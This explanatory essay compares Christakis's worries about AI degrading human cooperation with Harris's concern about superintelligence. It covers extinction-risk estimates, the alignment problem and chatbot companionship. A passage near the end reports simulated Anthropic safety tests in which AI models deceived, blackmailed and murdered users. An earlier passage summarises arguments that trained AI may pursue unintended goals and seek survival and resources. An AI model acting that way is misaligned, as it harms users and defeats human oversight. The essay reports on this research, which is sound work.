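Earlier in the Making Sense conversation, in a discussion of trust online, Christakis said people behave worse when nobody knows who they are, citing torturers in masks, guests at masked balls and rioters in a crowd. He still doesn't want to ban anonymity, because a ban would be useful to a totalitarian government. He prefers platforms that let people identify themselves and favour those who do. Harris suggested Twitter's old blue check mark as a model.

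Such checks once showed readers which person was speaking, but with AI they may also have to show that the speaker is a person. Harrell and Traeger's first study hints that, without them, people may suspect real people of being bots. After playing with a bot, people rated their next partner, who was a real person, about 0.3 points lower on a seven-point scale of how likely that partner was to be real. The difference disappeared in the second study, when the researchers paired players at random, so it may depend on how the new partner behaves.

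Christakis has himself been fooled by "AI slop", the low-quality AI-generated content that floods online feeds. His family calls him gullible, though he describes himself as trusting. He likes baby elephants, and Twitter's algorithm first showed him what he believes were genuine BBC photographs of them. It then showed him fake scenes of crocodiles attacking the calves and other animals rescuing them, which he at first thought were real.

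Harris wondered whether the slop problem might correct itself, as people stop caring about anything they see on channels without gatekeepers. Christakis agreed that it might. He expects people to return to reputable sources, perhaps pay more for reliability, and not believe a story until they have read it in *The Economist*. He cited no evidence for this prediction, which depends on people becoming selectively suspicious. People who have learned to doubt every picture may also doubt those from reputable sources, and people who enjoy the elephants may not care whether they are real.

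A return to gatekeepers would also have a drawback, as Christakis's best memory of Twitter illustrates. Around the start of the war in Ukraine, he came across a long thread by a specialist in maintaining military vehicles, who explained that the trucks' tyres were bursting because nobody had moved the trucks around properly. Christakis hadn't known that such an expert existed, and he read every word.

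## How do Christakis's social concerns compare with Harris's worry about superintelligence?

On *Making Sense* in 2026, Christakis told Harris that he has more or less stopped trying to form his own view of the danger of superintelligence. He listens to computer scientists and technology billionaires, and some promise an extraordinary future while others, just as expert, warn of disaster. He compared himself to Tevye in *Fiddler on the Roof*, who tells each of two men in an argument that he is right. When someone objects that they can't both be right, Tevye tells him that he is right too.

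The experts contradict each other less than Tevye's neighbours do, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% can still think AI will probably turn out wonderfully. Suspending judgement also doesn't settle how to act. A person who equally trusts two experts, one putting the risk at zero and the other at 20%, should act as though the risk were about 10%.

### Altman's odds

Christakis gave Sam Altman as his example of a worried expert. He remembered attending an event a year or two earlier where Altman put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 2%. Harris thought the figure had once been more like 20%, and suggested that Altman might have lowered it "in the interest of public relations". Either Christakis or Harris then called 2% terrifying and 20% "psychotic". The transcript has no speaker labels, and the wording fits either of them.

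Both numbers are recollections, and Altman's documented remarks don't confirm either. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (2026) repeats Altman's old line that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world", with some great companies in the meantime. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2023 he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. By July 2026 he was saying that AI probably wouldn't kill everyone, and he declined to give a figure, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026).

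Harris may have been thinking of other people. Three months before the conversation with Christakis, he had cited 20% as the typical answer from those building AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports an estimate of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, and estimates as high as 20% from Elon Musk.

### Harris's argument

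Harris based his case on three premises in a 2016 TED talk. The first is that intelligence comes from processing information in a physical system, so machines can have it as well as brains. The second is that people will keep improving their machines, and the third is that human intelligence is nowhere near the highest possible. If all three are true, people will eventually build machines far more intelligent than themselves, unless something stops them.

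None of the premises in Sam Harris's argument includes a date, which explains why he was puzzled that Hinton had started to worry only when progress sped up. In an April 2026 conversation with Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, Sam Harris called this "a non sequitur" (The Singju Post, 2026). He was a little hard on Hinton, because a shorter timetable leaves people less time to learn how to control a superintelligence, even if it doesn't make one more dangerous.

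Greater intelligence isn't dangerous by itself, so the argument also needs a premise about control. In StationLM's *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), a machine-made transcript of his conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Sam Harris describes the alignment problem as keeping superintelligent machines in line with human interests even as those interests change. The machines would have to remain open to correction and never form interests incompatible with human well-being. He told Tristan Harris that failure might mean people negotiating with something more powerful than they are, when "we can't take the power back".

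Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons to expect that failure. They argue that developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their goals line by line, so a system may behave well in training and pursue something strange afterwards. Whatever its goal, surviving and gathering resources will help the system achieve it, and the system could kill people as a side effect. Their Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years trying to solve the problem, then turned to warning the public because AI was improving much faster than the methods for controlling it.

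According to the programme's description (Making Sense, 2025), the two guests believe that superintelligent AI would "necessarily end humanity". Harris's argument requires only a serious chance of this, and he bases that chance on what the people building the technology say.

In StationLM's *More From Sam* (2025), an episode of his own programme from the end of that year, Harris says that the people building AI are all, in effect, telling the public there is a 20% chance they will destroy everything, while racing to finish. He compares them with the Manhattan Project physicists, who considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. As Harris remembers it, they put the chance at about one in 10,000, and he finds even that alarming. Altman's supposed 2% would be 200 times as high.

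Harris concedes that nobody can know the real probability, but he argues that people who believe they are taking such a risk with everyone's lives have no right to take it. This argument holds even if the 20% figure is badly wrong, though it doesn't apply to a developer who sincerely thinks the risk is negligible. Harris names Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, as perhaps the only prominent developer left who thinks so. In April, Sam Harris said he still had "no theory of mind" for people who knew the facts and weren't worried about anything. Tristan Harris suggested that some of them were lying.

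Harris had also expected more caution from the companies. Yudkowsky used to imagine a laboratory deciding whether to release a powerful AI from a sealed computer. Harris told him that companies didn't seem to be making this decision, since they released any plausibly useful model straight to the public. Harris acknowledged an exception seven months later, when Anthropic had just withheld a model from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws.

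Harris's last step concerns the harm AI could do even if alignment were never a problem and nobody misused it. A studio could make a perfect summer film on a laptop for $14, but it would no longer employ the people who would have shot it, edited it or catered for the crew. Harris doubts that a country unable to agree on the ethics of a universal basic income could share out the gains. He also asks what the United States would do if China got such a machine first, and puts the chance that it would "just bomb them" at 50-50. That number is a guess, but his worry about rivalry shapes his remedy more than his other worries do.

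### How the two concerns differ

| | Christakis | Harris |
|---|---|---|
| How capable must the AI be? | Barely capable at all: a colour-switching bot or a voice assistant will do | Far beyond the best humans for loss of control, less for job losses and misuse |
| How does the harm arise? | People pick up habits from machines, or respond to new incentives, and treat one another worse | A machine pursues goals that conflict with human ones, or rivals fight over a machine that works |
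| How soon? | Already, within minutes in some experiments | No date, though he thinks change is accelerating |
| What is the evidence? | Experiments, mostly short and with mixed results | Reasoning from premises, and the builders' own estimates |
| What should people do? | Test AI for its effects on bystanders, and design it to help people interact | Escape the arms race through international agreement, backed by an alliance of democracies |

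The two men differ most on whether people could recover from the harm they worry about. Christakis told Harris that the damage from communication technology was like the pollution of Boston Harbor, which people eventually cleaned up, and he expects the recovery to take half a generation. If he is right, a society can try a design, measure its effects on people and change it. Waiting for good evidence is therefore sensible for most of Christakis's concerns, but it might be fatal for Harris's, because people can't correct a mistake that has made them extinct.

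Tristan Harris described a similar asymmetry in April. A new cancer drug doesn't help stop an engineered pathogen, which could destroy the world in which cancer drugs matter. So listing AI's benefits doesn't answer a warning about catastrophe.

The remedies also differ in scale. A regulator could require a test of how children speak after a month with a voice assistant. Harris's plan needs cooperation from the United States, its allies and eventually China. He doesn't want to stop AI development, and he thinks no government would. He wants the democracies to have enough economic leverage to threaten China with "a plunge back into poverty", while offering to solve global problems jointly. It isn't clear that the threat and the offer would work together, because a government that fears economic ruin has another reason to want the most powerful AI for itself.

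### Are manners trivial beside extinction?

Even a 2% risk of extinction means an expected loss of about 160 million of the eight billion people now alive, not counting future generations. Children becoming ruder would not do as much harm, however many were affected. A government deciding how to divide its attention would have to put Harris's concern far ahead of Christakis's, provided that spending could reduce the risk.

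Christakis is deciding what to study as a sociologist, not how a government should divide its attention. He would probably contribute little to the technical problem of controlling a superintelligence, but he can find out things about people in groups that AI researchers mostly don't look for. He declined to discuss extinction because he lacked expertise, and he told Harris that the people who warn of it are "also right", so he can't fairly be counted among those who dismiss it.

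AI's social effects could also make it harder to deal with the risk of superintelligence. Sam Harris thinks the world could respond to AI if it could cooperate, and he blames its inability to do so on American politics, the country's retreat from its allies and its poor sources of information. Christakis studies cooperation and trust. If machines make people less willing to reciprocate, or if swarms of AI agents persuade them that everyone else holds some extreme view, agreement on AI becomes harder to reach. Tristan Harris makes a similar argument about social media, which he calls a "baby AI" that broke down shared reality before anyone had built a more capable one.

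This answers the charge of triviality in principle, but there is little evidence for it. A ten-round game between strangers is very different from a treaty between the United States and China. Governments also cooperate for reasons that have little to do with their citizens' courtesy, and during the Cold War they signed arms agreements with rivals they distrusted. The link to government cooperation is strongest for public misinformation and weakest for manners.

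### Evidence for a risk that nobody can test

Christakis can randomise people into groups and count how often they cooperate, but nobody can run a similar experiment on human extinction. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that the percentages people quote for that risk have no data behind them, lend authority to a wild claim and distract from what is really going on. Axios also says in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who signed the 2023 statement, told Fortune that her figure was "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess.

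The estimates cover different outcomes and periods. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a figure of about 20% for a single year, Wilkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*. He was counting any outcome in which misalignment stops people from going about life normally, including collateral damage. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a century, so Harris's claim that everyone close to the technology says something like 20% is too sweeping.

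Such figures also change as people repeat them. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later restates it as "by 2030". On Harris's podcast, one speaker remembered a number for Altman's odds that was ten times the other's.

Some commentators also doubt the speakers' motives. Hubinger made the remark weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, and Axios reports that many people took it for either a blunder or fear marketing. Such doubts matter more for Harris's argument, which relies heavily on what insiders believe, than for Yudkowsky and Soares's, which is about how AI systems come to have goals. But marketing is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, because Altman's bleakest remark is his oldest and he has become more reassuring as his company has grown.

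There is no experiment on extinction, but researchers can gather evidence by examining the steps that would lead to it. StationLM's summary accompanying the Yudkowsky and Soares transcript mentions simulated safety tests by Anthropic in which AI models deceived, blackmailed and murdered users within the scenario.

Such tests give some support to the premise about control, because they suggest that training can leave a model with aims nobody intended. But a simulation doesn't show what a far more capable model would do in the world, and it doesn't support any particular percentage.

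Christakis's experiments also give him less of an advantage than they seem to. His lab can measure what a bot does to 16 strangers in a few minutes, but his largest claims are about whole societies, which he can't randomly assign to have AI or not. Both men have to extrapolate from what people can observe, but Harris has to extrapolate much further.

### When the machines stop being dumb

AI agents have become far more capable since Christakis began promoting dumb AI, and it is fair to criticize his hopes for helpful bots as suited to a stage that is already passing. If an AI can solve a group's problem alone, nobody needs a bot to help the people solve it together. In Harris's example of the $14 film, there is no crew whose teamwork a bot could improve.

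A designer could still give a capable agent a modest role, such as offering people the chance to drop a free rider. But the colour bots were safe partners because they had a single rule and an error rate that the researchers set. Someone who gives a much more capable system the same role has to trust it not to pursue anything else, which is the alignment problem that worries Harris and his guests.

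Christakis's worry about spillovers applies to advanced AI as well as to simple machines. People seem more likely to carry habits over from a machine they treat as a person, and better AI is easier to treat that way. Both his concern and Harris's may therefore grow as AI improves.

Alignment as usually defined won't remove this problem. Harris's guests pointed out in 2025 that if developers deliberately built an AI to talk people into suicide and it succeeded, that would count as a success of alignment, because the AI did what its makers wanted. They would call it a failure of niceness. Christakis's obedient voice assistant is a very mild case of the same problem. Harris's world of perfect success is another case, since AI there does everything asked of it and people still suffer. Both men think that making AI do what its owners want is not enough, though Christakis reached that view from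 everyday technology and Harris from superintelligence.

### Harris on companionship and attention

Harris returned to the social effects of AI in July 2026, in a conversation with Paul Bloom, his partner in the argument about *Westworld*. StationLM's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) has a transcript of the free part. Harris said he had expected people to find it unsettling when machines could pass for human in conversation, but they got used to it at once, as if it were a calculator.

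Harris and his daughter were once laughing at a chatbot, which he thinks was Claude, because it kept failing to name a number below 1,000 that contained the letter A. He thought he heard its tone change, and he became uncomfortable. He wasn't worried about hurting it, since he has "really zero concern" that current chatbots are conscious. But the mockery felt like something nobody could, with a clear conscience, do to a person. He stays courteous with chatbots because he doesn't want to get into the habit of being rude, which is similar to Christakis's concern about children on the playground.

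Bloom's main subject was loneliness. He thinks people need to matter to someone, and that a friend who will talk to you at three in the morning shows that you matter by giving something up. In his view, a chatbot listens only because it was built to. Harris took this to mean that attention is valuable because it is scarce, and asked whether people would forget that once AI could supply it without limit. Bloom thought they might delude themselves.

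If people remember that a chatbot's attention takes no effort, it may not relieve their loneliness much. If they forget, a human friend who is sometimes tired or busy may start to seem inadequate, and the harm will spread to people who never use the chatbot.

Bloom saw a strong case for AI companions for old people in institutions, some of whom have nobody to talk to. Harris remembered when the best product for them was something like a stuffed baby seal that blinked, and was impressed by how far the technology had come. Bloom worried more about a child who spends every day with a chatbot that never gets bored, never wants to tell a story of its own and never needs an apology. He thought this could be corrosive and might leave the child unable to deal with real people. Christakis has a similar fear about voice assistants.
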